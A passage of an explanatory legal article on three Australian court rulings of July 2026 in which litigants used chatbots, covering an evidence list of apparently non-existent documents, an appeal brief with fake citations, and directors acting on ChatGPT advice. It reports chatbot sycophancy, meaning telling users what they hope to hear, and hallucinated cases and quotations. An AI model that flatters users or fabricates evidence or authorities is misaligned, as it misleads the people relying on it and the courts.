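# Australian courts and litigants who rely on AI: the rulings of July 2026

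## What were the three rulings, and which courts gave them?

In the first ten days of July 2026, three Australian courts ruled against people who had used, or seemed to have used, a chatbot for help with a legal problem. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Claude are forms of generative AI, software that produces new text or images in response to a prompt.

On 1 July, Judge Catherine Symons of the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia (FCFCOA) dismissed the claim in *Ba v Sterling Parts Australia Pty Ltd*. Weiman Ba, a delivery driver, had alleged that the Sterling Parts companies ended his work unlawfully. According to the news report *FCFCOA denies unlawful termination claim*, the judge declined to decide whether his claim had merit.

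On 2 July, Victoria's Court of Appeal decided *Nikolaou v State Trustees Limited*, a dispute over a dead man's estate. It refused the man's son leave to appeal, the permission he needed before the court would hear his appeal. The judges saw no prospect that the appeal would succeed.

On 10 July, Justice Ashley Black of the New South Wales (NSW) Supreme Court decided *In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)*, which some commentators cite as *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*. He found that two directors of a defence consulting firm had oppressed the third, meaning they had run the company in a way that was commercially unfair to him as a shareholder. He appointed a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of property for the court, to sell all of the company's shares (Cole and Cooper, *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*).

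*Federal Court denies leave to file pleading called ‘AI slop’*, a news report, dates the *Ba* judgment to 1 July. Dundas Lawyers' earlier *AI evidence misleading Court* gives 17 June, but that was the date of a previous order requiring Mr Ba to produce documents.

### AI in a court case and AI before one

AI came into the three cases at different points. Mr Ba and the son in *Nikolaou* were already in litigation, and each apparently used AI to prepare documents for a court. The Lanmar directors asked ChatGPT how to deal with a colleague before anyone had started a case. Their exchange mattered later because it helped to explain what they did to him.

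The timing affects which rules apply. Courts regulate the material that parties put before them, and several now have rules about AI. For example, the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia issued the *FCFCOA Practice Direction*, which covers all proceedings in that court, on 29 May 2026. (A practice direction tells a court's users how to conduct their cases.) Such rules did not apply to the Lanmar directors when they typed their questions, because there was no proceeding. Company law governed what they did next, and it would have applied in the same way if the plan had come from a friend or a management book.

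The distinction is not perfectly clear, because advice that someone takes before a dispute reaches court can easily become the draft of the court papers. Mr Ba was relying on a chatbot before he sued. Capelin, Setter and Torrisi (2026) report in *Judge issues “cautionary tale about the dangers of befriending Artificial Intelligence”* that he had called it his "industry expert" in earlier correspondence with Sterling Parts.

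The three courts also had different grounds for believing that anyone had used AI. Judge Symons inferred it from the documents and from Mr Ba's failure to produce the items they listed. *Victoria appeal court sees no prospect of success in AI-prepared case*, a news report, says only that the son in *Nikolaou* "apparently" used it. In *Lanmar*, Justice Black wrote that the directors "had plainly directed questions to ChatGPT", as quoted in *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*.

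### Some terms

Two faults of generative AI come up often in these cases. The better known is hallucination, which is made-up output presented as fact. Justice Needham, in the Federal Court of Australia's *AI and the Courts in 2025* (2025), gives the example of *Luck v Secretary, Services Australia*, in which a woman relied on a non-existent case when she asked a judge to step aside. The judges suspected that the case came from a chatbot, and they removed its name from their published reasons so that other AI systems would not repeat it.

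Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. A worker who asks whether his sacking was illegal, and plainly hopes that it was, may get a "yes" that the facts do not support. In *Ba*, Judge Symons thought this "sycophantic tendency" made the models especially dangerous without careful checking. Sycophancy is also harder to catch than hallucination. An opposing lawyer can discover within minutes that a case was invented, but the user may be the only person who ever sees an over-encouraging opinion.

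A pleading is the formal document in which a party sets out the facts and claims it relies on. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Barron v BT Funds Management Ltd (Leave to File)* (2026), a man suing over disability insurance asked to file a new pleading of more than 400 paragraphs in very small type. The previous version had 56. He agreed that generative AI had produced the new one, and Justice Stewart refused to let him file it.

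A costs order requires one party, or its lawyer, to pay some or all of another party's legal costs. In *Murray on behalf of the Wamba Wemba Native Title Claim Group* (2025), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia made a costs order against a firm of solicitors whose AI-generated documents contained false citations. The solicitors had to pay personally the costs this had caused the other side.

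### Where the courts sit and whose decisions bind whom

Australia has federal courts and separate courts in each state and territory, with the High Court at the top. The High Court's decisions bind every lower court in the country, as the Rule of Law Education Centre's *Australian Court Hierarchy* shows in a chart. Below the High Court, judges must generally follow the courts that hear appeals from them. They are bound by the reasoning a higher court needed to reach its result, but not by its passing remarks (*obiter dicta*), which may still persuade them.

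The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia (FCFCOA) has two divisions. Division 1 hears family law appeals and the most complex family law trials. Mr Ba's case was in Division 2, an intermediate court that also hears migration, bankruptcy and employment cases, among others. Division 2 has 87 judges, according to the court's *About the Courts*. Judge Symons's decision does not bind the other 86, although judges of the same court usually follow one another unless they think a colleague was clearly wrong.

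A party who loses an employment case in Division 2 has 28 days to appeal to the Federal Court, whose decisions on employment law Division 2 must follow. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *About the appellate jurisdiction*, one judge normally hears the appeal unless a judge considers that it should go to a larger bench, called a Full Court. The only further appeal is to the High Court, which must first grant "special leave", and few litigants should count on getting it. In the High Court of Australia's *Gogulwar v H.B. Fuller Company Australia Pty Limited* (2026), two judges refused special leave, in three short paragraphs, to an applicant who had lost in Division 2 and the Federal Court.

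The Fair Work Commission is the national workplace tribunal, not a court, so it is outside this hierarchy of courts. Its procedures are meant for people without lawyers. Many employment disputes start there, including dismissal claims under the "general protections", the provisions of the Fair Work Act 2009 that forbid an employer to punish a person for having or using a workplace right. The Commission first tries to settle such a claim. If that fails, the worker can take it to a court such as Division 2, or both sides can agree to let the Commission decide it.

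The Fair Work Commission may also have to decide whether a claim can go ahead. In *Kunal Balhara v EZYDental Australia Pty LTD* (2025), the company objected that Balhara had never been its employee. Deputy President Farouque found that he had been, and let the application proceed. Such rulings do not bind courts.

*Nikolaou* and *Lanmar* both come from state Supreme Courts, but from different levels. Victoria's Court of Appeal, the highest court in the state, decided *Nikolaou*. Three judges usually sit on an appeal there, and most appeals need leave. The son was challenging an order of an associate judge, a judicial officer in the Supreme Court's Trial Division. The Court of Appeal's decisions bind that division and the lower Victorian courts, so *Nikolaou* formally has the most authority of the three rulings. Its comments on AI probably carry less weight than that implies, because the judges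 could have refused leave without them.

Justice Black decided *Lanmar* as a trial judge. The case was in a state court because state Supreme Courts can hear cases under the Corporations Act 2001, a federal statute. An appeal from his decision would go to the NSW Court of Appeal and then, with special leave, to the High Court. Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, rightly cautions against relying heavily on a first-instance decision in a dispute between three shareholders in a private company. Other judges may find Justice Black's reasoning useful but do not have to adopt it.

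None of the three rulings therefore sets the law on AI for the whole country. A judge in Queensland would be free to take a different view.

### People without lawyers, and how far a judge can help them

Mr Ba was a self-represented litigant, meaning he ran his case without a lawyer. Such litigants account for 68 of the 87 known Australian cases of AI misuse in *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), a review by CFLP, a research centre on the legal profession.

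Money is the obvious reason to go without a lawyer, especially for the "missing middle", who earn too much for legal aid and too little to pay a lawyer's fees. But some people start with a lawyer and lose one. Hearsay's *Is the Court in a Civil Cause a Neutral Umpire* compares two appeal judgments from 2025 in which this happened. In *Turner v Norwalk Precast Burial Systems*, a large law firm began the case but stopped acting two and a half years later, and Mr Turner went to trial with a friend to help him. In *Chalik v Chalik*, a man parted with his solicitor after three days of trial and made the closing submissions himself.

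The same two judgments are a good guide to what a judge may do for someone in that position. Mr Turner blamed a missing part in his septic tank for repeated infections. He told the trial judge more than once that he would get important evidence by cross-examining the manufacturer's witnesses. The judge, who was patient with him throughout, answered that he had to prove his own case. After Mr Turner closed his case, the manufacturer called no witnesses and argued that he had not proved that the tank made him ill, and the judge agreed.

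Victoria's Court of Appeal sent the case back. It held that, before Mr Turner closed his case, the judge should have told him that the other side might call none of its witnesses and that he could call them himself. The court said that how much help a judge must give depends on the person and the case, including the person's education, health and command of English. Its guiding principles were "fairness and balance".

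In *Chalik*, the NSW Court of Appeal rejected Mr Chalik's argument that the trial court should have ordered the parties to redraft their pleadings because he had not understood what pleadings were supposed to contain. Chief Justice Bell also disagreed with a recent judgment in which another judge of his court had written of an "obligation to ensure" that people do not miss rights or arguments because they lack legal skill. He called this "far too absolute" and preferred an older statement that a court must explain its rules patiently and may be lenient about compliance, but must see that people obey them because the opponent has rights too.

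Hearsay presents the two judgments as arguably in contrast. They do differ in tone, but their facts make them easier to reconcile. Mr Turner had misunderstood how a trial runs, which a judge can explain without taking sides. Mr Chalik wanted the court to repair his legal case. Both courts accept that a judge should explain procedure but not act as one party's adviser. They differ most over gaps in the evidence. Victorian judges may sometimes need to identify the issues and the state of the evidence on each, while the NSW decisions that the Chief Justice relied on recognise no duty to warn people that their evidence falls short. He made his remarks in passing, so the point may not be settled even in NSW.

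On either view, a judge cannot tell worried litigants what they most want to know, which is whether their case is any good and which argument to run. A chatbot will answer both questions in seconds. Justice Needham has seen the effect in court, where people who had struggled to express themselves suddenly cite *Briginshaw*, a 1938 High Court decision about standards of proof. She asks them whether they are using generative AI, assuring them that there is "no wrong answer". They usually are. She then warns them of the risks and asks them to disclose their AI use in any documents they file.

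Her gentleness has a limit, because people without lawyers must not mislead the court, even though they don't owe it a lawyer's paramount duty or answer to a regulator. Under the FCFCOA's practice direction, every court user, expressly including the self-represented, must not mislead the court, the other parties or their lawyers, and not understanding how AI works is no excuse.

The principle applies independently of the practice direction, which came out in May 2026. Eight months earlier, the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia decided *Helmold & Mariya (No 2)* (2025), in which a party to a family law appeal had filed AI-written documents that cited fictitious cases. The court held that this breached a party's obligation not to mislead the court or the opponent.

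## Why did a delivery driver lose his claim before its merits were heard?

Mr Ba lost because he did not hand over the documents his claim relied on. Judge Symons thought an AI tool had written the list of those documents, but the order that ended the claim did not depend on who or what had written it. Most of the commentary on the case concerns her remarks about AI.

### The job and the claim

Mr Ba drove for Sterling Parts from November 2021 until 29 September 2025, according to Dundas Lawyers. He sued two companies, Sterling Parts Australia Pty Ltd and Sterling Parts (Melbourne) Pty Ltd. They had treated him as an independent contractor, meaning someone in business on his own account. He said he was really an employee of one or the other.

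Australasian Lawyer's *FCFCOA denies unlawful termination claim of man who put ‘blind faith’* reports his allegation that the company cut off the access he needed to do the job after he raised concerns about his working conditions, his classification as a contractor and his entitlements.

Mr Ba relied on section 340(1) of the Fair Work Act, the general protection against "adverse action", such as dismissal, over a workplace right. Asking an employer about pay or conditions can count as using such a right, so he had a case if he was an employee and lost his job because he asked. Capelin and colleagues report that he also claimed underpayments, unpaid annual leave and superannuation, the retirement contributions that employers must make.

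He would have had to get past at least two issues before a court examined the companies' motives, and one was his status. The Fair Work Commission treated status as a preliminary question in *Balhara* and decided it in the worker's favour. The worker lost on status in another Commission case, *Buschman v Good to Great Schools Australia*. Deputy President Dobson found that Upwork, an American online labour platform, had engaged Ms Buschman, so the Fair Work Act did not cover her claim.

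Mr Ba also had to show that he had exercised a workplace right. HRD's *Court rules worker's ATO email did not exercise a workplace right* describes a claim that failed on this point in August 2026, in the same court as his. A marketing executive lost her job three days after sending an email that chased a leave request and pointed out an error in her tax office records. The court found that she had not exercised a workplace right by sending the email, so the employer never had to prove why it had dismissed her.

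An employer normally has to prove its reason once a worker gets that far. This helps workers a good deal, because few have documents that show what a manager was thinking. Mr Ba needed evidence of how he had worked and what he had asked, but he did not need documents showing a motive.

Both companies denied, for different reasons, that his claim had any merit. No court has decided whether they were right. Judge Symons wrote that Mr Ba would not have "the benefit of the Court's adjudication" on the merits, in a passage that the law firm Swaab quotes in full. Dundas Lawyers wrongly reports a finding that the companies breached section 340(1).

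### The list of 38 documents

On 2 February 2026 Mr Ba filed four documents with the court. One was a "Schedule of Documents" (the "Evidence List" in the judgment). It had 38 entries in three schedules, numbered EV-001 to EV-038. Each entry included a "Key Point" that the listed document supposedly proved.

Dundas Lawyers gives the examples of EV-014, a "Vehicle & Operating Cost Policy"; EV-028, "Daily delivery schedules"; and EV-033, a "Three-Tier Management Structure". Mr Ba cited these numbers throughout his statement of claim to support allegations that Sterling Parts controlled his work and that he depended on it for his income.

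The list covered relevant subjects, since who pays for the van and who sets the timetable help to distinguish an employee from a contractor. A real policy on vehicle costs could have been valuable evidence. But some of the titles look odd. "Three-Tier Management Structure" reads more like a heading in an argument than the title of a company document. A chatbot asked to suggest evidence for an employment claim might well produce a list like this, and a user might then mistake the suggestions for documents he had.

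The companies had a practical reason to insist on seeing the documents, because they could not sensibly admit or deny what a policy showed without reading it. A respondent has to answer a pleading allegation by allegation, and a court may treat any allegation the respondent does not deny as admitted. According to Dundas Lawyers, the judge considered that Mr Ba had effectively denied the companies procedural fairness, because they could not understand the case against them.

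### From the first requests to the dismissal

The companies first wrote to Mr Ba, who sent back "summaries" of the documents or attached the list again. Judge Symons later traced a "pattern of obstruction and prevarication" back to 30 March.

One of the letters came from Mr Tang, the solicitor for the second company. He reminded Mr Ba, who had called his chatbot his "industry expert", of that description and referred him to the court's practice note on AI. He also warned that the company might seek costs if Mr Ba went on misusing chatbots, for instance by having one generate evidence. If Mr Tang meant the practice direction of 29 May, the argument over the documents was already about two months old when he sent this warning.

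The companies also served a notice to produce, a formal demand that another party hand over particular documents. This is narrower than discovery, in which a party usually has to search for documents relevant to the case and list them. In Division 2, discovery requires a court declaration that it is appropriate in the interests of the administration of justice, according to the explanatory statement to the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *General Federal Law Rules 2025* (2025). The companies wanted only the items that Mr Ba had already numbered and described.

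He still did not produce them. A registrar, a court officer who handles procedure, gave him directions that the judge considered clear. *AI won't prove an unfair dismissal* (McNamara, 2026) quotes the judge's finding that his conduct continued despite those directions.

The companies then asked for a self-executing order, which sets a final deadline and states in advance what will happen if a party misses it. Judge Symons made the order on 17 June, giving Mr Ba until 24 June to produce copies of the listed documents or explain whether any were beyond his control. If he did neither, he would lose his case.

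The option to explain was important because it let Mr Ba say if a delivery schedule was in Sterling Parts' files rather than his own. It is less clear whether admitting that a document had never existed would have satisfied the order, but an admission would at least have given the judge a reason to consider letting him start again with an accurate list.

Instead he sent a "Submission Letter". In it he referred to some photographs, which he did not provide, and to an email from the second company terminating his work, which he did. That email was the only one of the 38 items that he ever produced. (McNamara reports that he produced none, but Capelin and colleagues, Australasian Lawyer and Dundas Lawyers all mention the email.)

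Mr Ba suggested that he had not understood what he needed to provide. The judge knew that English was not his first language, but called the suggestion disingenuous and described him as "deliberately obtuse".

Mr Turner, in the septic tank case, needed more explanation than he got. More explanation would probably not have helped Mr Ba, because the companies, a registrar and a judge had all told him to produce documents that he had listed himself.

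On 1 July Judge Symons dismissed the claim with "little hesitation" under rule 5.07(a) of the court's general federal law rules. Rule 5.07 covers self-executing orders and is identical to a Federal Court rule, so the court did not need a new power to deal with AI.

### What the judge said about AI

Judge Symons inferred that "an AI tool of some description" had generated the list, but she did not identify the program Mr Ba had used. She also inferred that the documents did not exist, did not match their descriptions, or both.

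The court had put its suspicion to Mr Ba. He replied, according to Swaab, that "all of the decisions are made by myself". Even if true, this does not answer the question, because a person can decide for himself to file whatever a chatbot gives him.

The inference seems fair, because Mr Ba had described a chatbot as his expert before he sued, his reply was not a denial, and he could not produce 37 of the 38 documents on a list he had filed himself. It is still an inference, since people can also invent evidence without software. It made little difference to the companies whether the documents were imaginary or only mislabelled, because they could not identify them in either case.

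#### The practice direction

Mr Ba filed his list almost four months before the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia issued its practice direction on AI, but Judge Symons still considered his conduct in light of the direction. She saw no evidence that he had assessed whether the AI's output was suitable for his case, or whether the list referred to accurate, relevant and authentic documents. Australasian Lawyer, which reports this part of the judgment, does not mention any discussion of the timing.

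The timing is probably not a serious objection, because the direction makes people responsible for documents they rely on as well as documents they file, and Mr Ba was still relying on the list in June. The judge also did not need the direction to reach her result. Mr Ba had failed to comply with an order addressed to him personally, and the duty not to mislead a court already existed, as the same court had held in *Helmold* in 2025.

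The direction does not require most court users to volunteer that they have used generative AI, but they should be able to explain their use if somebody asks. Swaab is therefore slightly misleading when it writes that the court suspected Mr Ba of failing to disclose his use of AI "in accordance with" the practice note. Mr Ba's silence in February would have complied even if the direction had been in force, but his answer when the court raised the matter is harder to defend.

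#### AI as an assistant and as a legal adviser

Judge Symons did not object to AI in general. She acknowledged its appeal to people without lawyers, particularly those working in a second language. She thought AI tools could usefully organise existing material, summarise information from elsewhere, or give a first indication of legal points that the user can then check, such as whether a time limit applies.

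An evidence list could easily have been a use of this kind. If Mr Ba had photographed 38 real documents and asked a chatbot to number and describe them, the result might have looked much like the list he filed, and it would have saved everyone time.

She objected to AI that "answers a job description for legal advisor". An AI tool is not a lawyer and holds no practising certificate, and no Australian jurisdiction authorises it to give legal advice. It owes no duty to the court or to the user's interests, and no professional standards govern how it deals with the other side. She wrote that whatever tool Mr Ba used "did not care" whether its material was true.

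The lack of any duty explains more about what went wrong than the lack of a practising certificate, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for giving good advice. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia reminds lawyers in the practice direction that they may allege only facts that have a proper basis. A solicitor who wanted to cite 38 documents in a pleading would therefore have asked to see them, and Mr Ba would have found out at the first meeting that he had only an email and perhaps some photographs.

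#### Abuse of process and contempt

In considering how serious the conduct was, the judge noted that the list was misleading, had caused problems from the start of the case, and could undermine the court's authority and reputation if reliance on it continued. She wrote that this "arguably gave rise to an abuse of process". The conduct also came close to contempt of court, which can lead to a fine or prison.

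Her view that an abuse was arguable is understandable. Using court procedure in a way that is unfair to the other side can be an abuse of process, and the two companies had spent months trying to find out what evidence they had to meet. But she said only "arguably" because she did not need to decide the point, and she did not find Mr Ba in contempt. Dundas Lawyers therefore overstates her view when it reports that his reliance on the list "constituted" an abuse.

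The court could in principle have punished Mr Ba for contempt as well as dismissing his claim. Its rules expressly preserve its power to punish contempt alongside its powers over parties who default, as the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia notes in the explanatory statement.

### Would the case have ended the same way without AI?

The result would almost certainly have been the same if Mr Ba had made up the list himself, because the order of 17 June required him to produce documents or explain why he could not, and he did neither. Even without a self-executing order, the court can make orders under the rules against an applicant who is in default.

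But if he had not consulted a chatbot, there might have been no such list. A driver who wrote his own claim would probably have attached the termination email, some photographs and whatever messages or payment records he had, and described the rest from memory. His testimony would have been evidence, and he could have asked the court to make the companies disclose their delivery schedules and policies. The claim might have been weak, and he might have lost, but the companies could have answered it and a judge could have decided whether he was an employee.

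AI probably created the problem that led to the dismissal, though it was not the legal ground for it. Mr Ba then made the problem fatal to his claim by defending the list, when he had nearly three months, between 30 March and 24 June, to withdraw it. The rules allow parties to amend their pleadings, with the court's permission where they need it. He might have saved the case by admitting early that a chatbot had drafted the list and filing a shorter claim based on what he really had.

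Ms Buschman had also used AI to prepare a general protections claim. She certified that she had checked its work carefully, but it emerged during the proceedings that she had read only the excerpts from past cases that the AI had shown her. Deputy President Dobson found that the case law "was incorrectly applied and gave false hope". Even so, she got a ruling on whether the Fair Work Act covered her. A tribunal can read and reject bad legal arguments like those her AI produced, but Mr Ba's AI had apparently produced evidence that nobody could inspect, which left the court with much less to decide.

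Instead of dismissing the claim, Judge Symons could in theory have removed every reference to the missing documents and let the rest continue. The practice direction mentions disregarding material as one possible response to the misuse of AI, and the rules allow a court to strike out part of a pleading. But the references ran through the whole statement of claim, so there may not have been much left. The companies would also have had to start again after five months, against an opponent who had given no sign that he would use another chance well. Dismissal seems defensible on those facts, although it meant that the court did not examine whether the driver had been wronged.

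The judge wrote that it would be unsatisfactory if the misuse of AI led to a good or arguable claim being "thrown on the proverbial scrap heap". She attributed the outcome to Mr Ba's decision to place "blind faith" in his AI "legal expert".

The published commentaries mention no appeal, and no order that Mr Ba pay the companies' costs, despite Mr Tang's warning. The Fair Work Act limits costs orders in cases like this one, but section 570 allows them where a party's unreasonable conduct has caused the other side expense. Swaab argues that a person who files unchecked hallucinations, and is then not fully candid about using AI, clearly meets that test. The argument looks strong in Mr Ba's case, particularly since the companies had warned him what might happen.

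## Why was the son in the estate case refused leave to appeal?

The son in *Nikolaou* lost because his evidence was insufficient. He wanted the court to act on a copy of a will that his father had signed in 1990, but the original was missing and he could not show that his father had not destroyed it. Unlike Mr Ba, he had a judge rule on the substance of his case, and the Court of Appeal then read the evidence itself. His written argument, apparently prepared with AI, cited cases that did not exist, but he would probably have lost even with an argument free of errors.

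### Eighteen years without a will

The father died on 22 August 2005, leaving a wife and three children. The son was the second child. The family dealt with the estate as an intestacy, on the basis that he had left no valid will. In an intestacy, the law divides the property by a fixed formula, and a court gives someone "letters of administration", the authority to collect the property and share it out. The widow obtained them in 2009.

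As *Victoria appeal court sees no prospect of success in AI-prepared case* recounts, State Trustees Limited, a trustee company owned by the Victorian government, became the widow's guardian in 2017. In January 2022 the court removed her as administrator because of her age, failing health and cognitive impairment, and appointed the son. On 22 December 2023 the court replaced him with State Trustees. The estate had not yet been fully distributed.

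On 19 March 2024, less than three months after he lost the position, the son asked the court to revoke the letters of administration. He relied on a copy of a will dated 12 October 1990. The will named the eldest child as executor, the person who carries out a will, but its terms were much better for the son than the intestacy formula.

The parties accepted that the 1990 will had existed, that the father had signed it properly, and that it had revoked any earlier will. The associate judge found, from the evidence of the solicitor who prepared the will, that the copy was accurate and that the father had kept the original himself. The associate judge nevertheless dismissed the son's application on 10 October 2025.

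The finding about who kept the original damaged the son's case. The solicitor's evidence proved what the will had said, which the son needed, but it also raised an old presumption about missing wills.

### The presumption that a missing will was destroyed

If a person kept a properly signed will and nobody can find it after their death, a court presumes that they destroyed it to revoke it. The reasoning is that most people look after their wills, so the most likely explanation for a missing one is that its owner changed their mind. The Privy Council's *Allan v Morrison* (1900), an appeal to London from New Zealand, is a classic statement of the rule. The High Court of Australia's *McCauley v McCauley* (1910) dealt with the same presumption in a case from NSW.

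The presumption has two parts, destruction and intention. Someone who throws out a will with a pile of old newspapers has destroyed it but has not revoked it, because revocation requires the intention to revoke. A party can therefore defeat the presumption by showing that the person lost the will or destroyed it by accident, or that somebody else destroyed it.

The burden of proof is split between the two sides. In a case about a 1993 will, published by Queensland Judgments, the side that said the will had been revoked first had to trace it to the dead man's possession. The other side had to rebut the presumption of revocation only after that was done. In *Nikolaou*, the solicitor's evidence traced the will to the dead man's possession, so the son had to rebut the presumption.

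Mondaq's *Deceased estate dilemma* lists what a person who relies on a copy of a will should bring to court, including proof that the copy is complete and accurate, details of the searches for the original, an account of how it was lost, and anything the dead person said or did that suggests they still regarded the document as their will.

Evidence of the last kind can be very strong. Ms Jaksic, a Sydney artist with a $24 million estate, made a will in 2015 that nobody could find when she died in 2022. One of her nieces argued that Ms Jaksic had revoked it and so died without a will. But earlier in 2022 Ms Jaksic had signed a codicil, a document that amends a will, leaving a property in Surry Hills to friends and confirming the rest of the 2015 will. According to Baron's *Probate court recognises informal codicil revives missing will in 24m estate dispute* (2025), the judge rejected the niece's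 argument even though nobody had witnessed the codicil. The niece lost again in the NSW Court of Appeal. When she sought special leave to appeal, the High Court of Australia, in *Jaksic-Repac v Dundjerski* (2026), saw no reason to doubt the Court of Appeal's reasoning.

It also helps if the original never reached the person who made the will, because that person could hardly have destroyed it. The Lawyer Mag's *Queensland Supreme Court admits to probate copy of will* describes *Re Wan*, in which the lawyer sent the client a copy of his 2009 will and kept the original, which later went missing in dealings between solicitors. The court accepted a photocopy without holding a hearing.

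The father in *Nikolaou* had kept the original will for up to 15 years before he died. To rebut the presumption, the son might have called a relative who had seen the will shortly before the death, or produced a letter in which his father referred to it as still in force. The published account mentions no such evidence.

### The son's explanation

He offered a different explanation, which was that a solicitor who had acted for his mother destroyed the will in 2009.

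If true, this would have been a complete answer, because the father died in 2005 and could not have destroyed a will that still existed in 2009. But the son was making a very serious accusation against a solicitor, and courts expect strong evidence before they make a finding like that, a principle for which lawyers usually cite *Briginshaw*. The headnote to *Allan v Morrison* even refers to a presumption against "fraudulent abstraction", the dishonest removal of a will.

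The associate judge preferred the solicitor's evidence to the son's, and the Court of Appeal thought the judge's explanation was clear and compelling. The court called the son's evidence implausible and found many reasons not to believe it.

One reason was that the court considered two of his claims contradictory. He said that a solicitor had destroyed the 1990 will, and that he had searched for it five years later, in 2014 and 2015. Both claims could be true if he learned of the destruction only after the searches.

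His appointment as administrator in 2022 was at least as awkward for him. If he had always known about the will, he had agreed to administer the estate as an intestacy despite knowing of a document that would have divided it differently and put his elder sibling in charge. The court found that he had not explained why. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a belief that a missing will has no legal effect, but he needed to give one.

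The Court of Appeal also observed that the evidence of the solicitor who drew up the will did not bear on the important question of what happened to the will after it left his office. The same was true of most of what the son could prove, because he had good evidence about 1990 but very little about the years from then until his father's death.

### What an applicant for leave must show

Until November 2014, a party who lost a civil case in Victoria could usually appeal against the final decision without permission. Parliament changed this because hopeless appeals were using up the court's time and the other side's money (Charnley 2015, *An appealing change*). Under section 14C of the Supreme Court Act 1986, the Court of Appeal may now grant leave to appeal only if it is satisfied that the appeal has "a real prospect of success".

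The court has interpreted "real" to mean "not fanciful", and an applicant does not have to show that the appeal will probably succeed. In *Kennedy v Shire of Campaspe*, the first important decision on the test, a woman tripped on a pavement and sued the council. The trial judge thought she had an arguable case in negligence but held that a statute gave the council a defence. The Court of Appeal granted leave because earlier Victorian decisions did not support the defence, and she won the appeal.

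Ms Kennedy could point to a specific legal error. The son had a harder case because the associate judge had heard the evidence, disbelieved him and explained why. Appeal courts can overturn such findings but are reluctant to, particularly when the judge saw the witnesses.

According to the news report on *Nikolaou*, the court saw no merit in the application "under s 14D(3)". That subsection deals with applications that are "totally without merit", not with the test for leave. The same phrase appears beside section 14D(3) in a summary of a tenant's failed case in Law Library Victoria's *Victorian Supreme Court judgments*. The Court of Appeal therefore probably found the son's application totally without merit, which is worse than failing the test for leave.

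The court can decide an application for leave on the documents alone. An applicant who loses this way can normally ask at least two judges to reconsider at an oral hearing, but not if the court has found the application totally without merit. Anyone whose application is decided on the documents therefore depends heavily on the written case, which sets out the applicant's argument.

Raising an important legal issue is not enough to get leave for a hopeless appeal either. Charnley contrasts this with the High Court, which considers public importance when deciding whether to grant special leave. The judges could not have granted leave in *Nikolaou* in order to give guidance on AI, even if they had wanted to.

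### The written case

The Supreme Court of Victoria's *Practice Note SC CA 3 Civil applications and appeals* (2026) limits a written case to ten pages and requires an accompanying list of authorities that identifies the exact passage relied on in each. One of its aims is for parties to argue their grounds "by reference to what took place at trial". In a guide for people without lawyers, the Supreme Court of Victoria (2018) says they must be able to identify clearly where the judge went wrong, and recommends getting the transcript and the judge's written reasons before deciding whether to appeal.

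The son's written case contained multiple references to non-existent or irrelevant authorities. The court said that people may use AI to help prepare written submissions but should understand that its output can be incorrect, biased or misleading. They are responsible for checking that their documents are accurate and relevant. The court's practice note on AI, SC Gen 25, also makes users answerable for what they file, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria*.

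The judges also said that litigants should not rely on AI to produce a document that persuasively addresses the real issues in the case. The son's written case had not addressed them persuasively.

To cure this, the son needed to explain the searches of 2014 and 2015 and his acceptance of the appointment in 2022, and to show why the associate judge should have believed him rather than the solicitor. That required close knowledge of the evidence. Checking every citation and deleting the false cases would have made the document honest and much less irritating to read. But even sound authorities on missing wills would not have helped him, because the presumption is more than a century old and the associate judge had applied it correctly.

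### How much the AI mattered

The Court of Appeal refused the son leave because of the evidence, not the false citations. AI made very little difference to the result. He had already lost once, in October 2025, before he filed the written case that drew the criticism.

A good barrister might have found a better argument than the one the son filed, but it is hard to see what. A party can ask the Court of Appeal to receive evidence that the first judge did not have, so a new witness who had seen the will in 2004 might have made a difference, but better drafting could not have produced such a witness.

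A lawyer could have helped most by advising him not to appeal. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, so one may have encouraged him to go on, but there is no evidence of what he asked it or what it answered. People also brought hopeless appeals over family estates long before chatbots existed.

The document still did some harm. Somebody had to look for the cases that did not exist, and State Trustees had to respond to a largely irrelevant argument. The son also used up his ten pages without addressing the findings against him.

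### *Oberoi v Douglas*

The Court of Appeal had seen a similar document four months earlier in *Oberoi v Douglas*, decided on 5 March 2026. Part of the applicant's written case appeared to be written by AI. Maddocks' *AI in Court* (2026), a law firm's review of estate litigation, reports that this part cited non-existent authorities and contained "hallucinated quotations from real cases".

The false quotations are the more troublesome of the two. If the case is real, the citation looks sound in a legal database search, and a reader has to look for the words in the judgment to discover that no judge wrote them.

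The court directed its remarks in *Oberoi* at lawyers. Justice Walker said it was not acceptable for solicitors or barristers to use AI to produce court documents "unless the product of that use is independently and thoroughly verified". The court stressed that practitioners are personally responsible for the accuracy of what they file. It had good reason for concern. In *Re Walker* (2025), another will dispute in the Supreme Court of Victoria, a solicitor had relied on AI-drafted submissions that cited imaginary cases.

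In *Nikolaou* the court addressed litigants instead, in milder terms, but asked much the same of them. Lawyers are trained to check authorities and have ready access to the law reports. People also hire them largely to judge which cases are relevant, and the son would have had to decide for himself whether a real case applied to a missing will.

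## How did ChatGPT's advice figure in the dispute between company directors?

ChatGPT gave two directors of Lanmar Pty Ltd a plan for dealing with an underperforming employee, and they used it against a fellow director who owned a third of the company. The plan was bad advice on Australian law. But the two directors already wanted him gone when they asked for it, and Justice Black decided the case on how they had treated him.

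### Three equal owners

Lanmar is a Canberra firm, launched in 2020, that sells engineering, asset management and advisory services, mainly to the Department of Defence. It had about 40 employees. Its three directors were Martin Drebber, Peter O'Connor and Drew Landes, and each controlled a holding company that owned a third of the shares. Mr Landes's holding company, WLLHLL Holdings, brought the case.

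When three people own equal shares in a company, any two can outvote the third on most decisions, though changing the company's constitution (its internal rules) takes 75% of the votes. The third owner usually can't sell their shares and leave, because few outsiders want a minority stake in a private company that two other people control.

Mr Landes's side alleged that the owners had agreed in about April 2021 to run the business by the "Lanmar Principles". Under these, all three would take part in management, and they would consider each owner's efforts when deciding whether to divide the profits unequally. Nobody claimed that the principles were legally binding. But if the allegation is right, the owners had already agreed to discuss paying a colleague less if he was not doing his share of the work.

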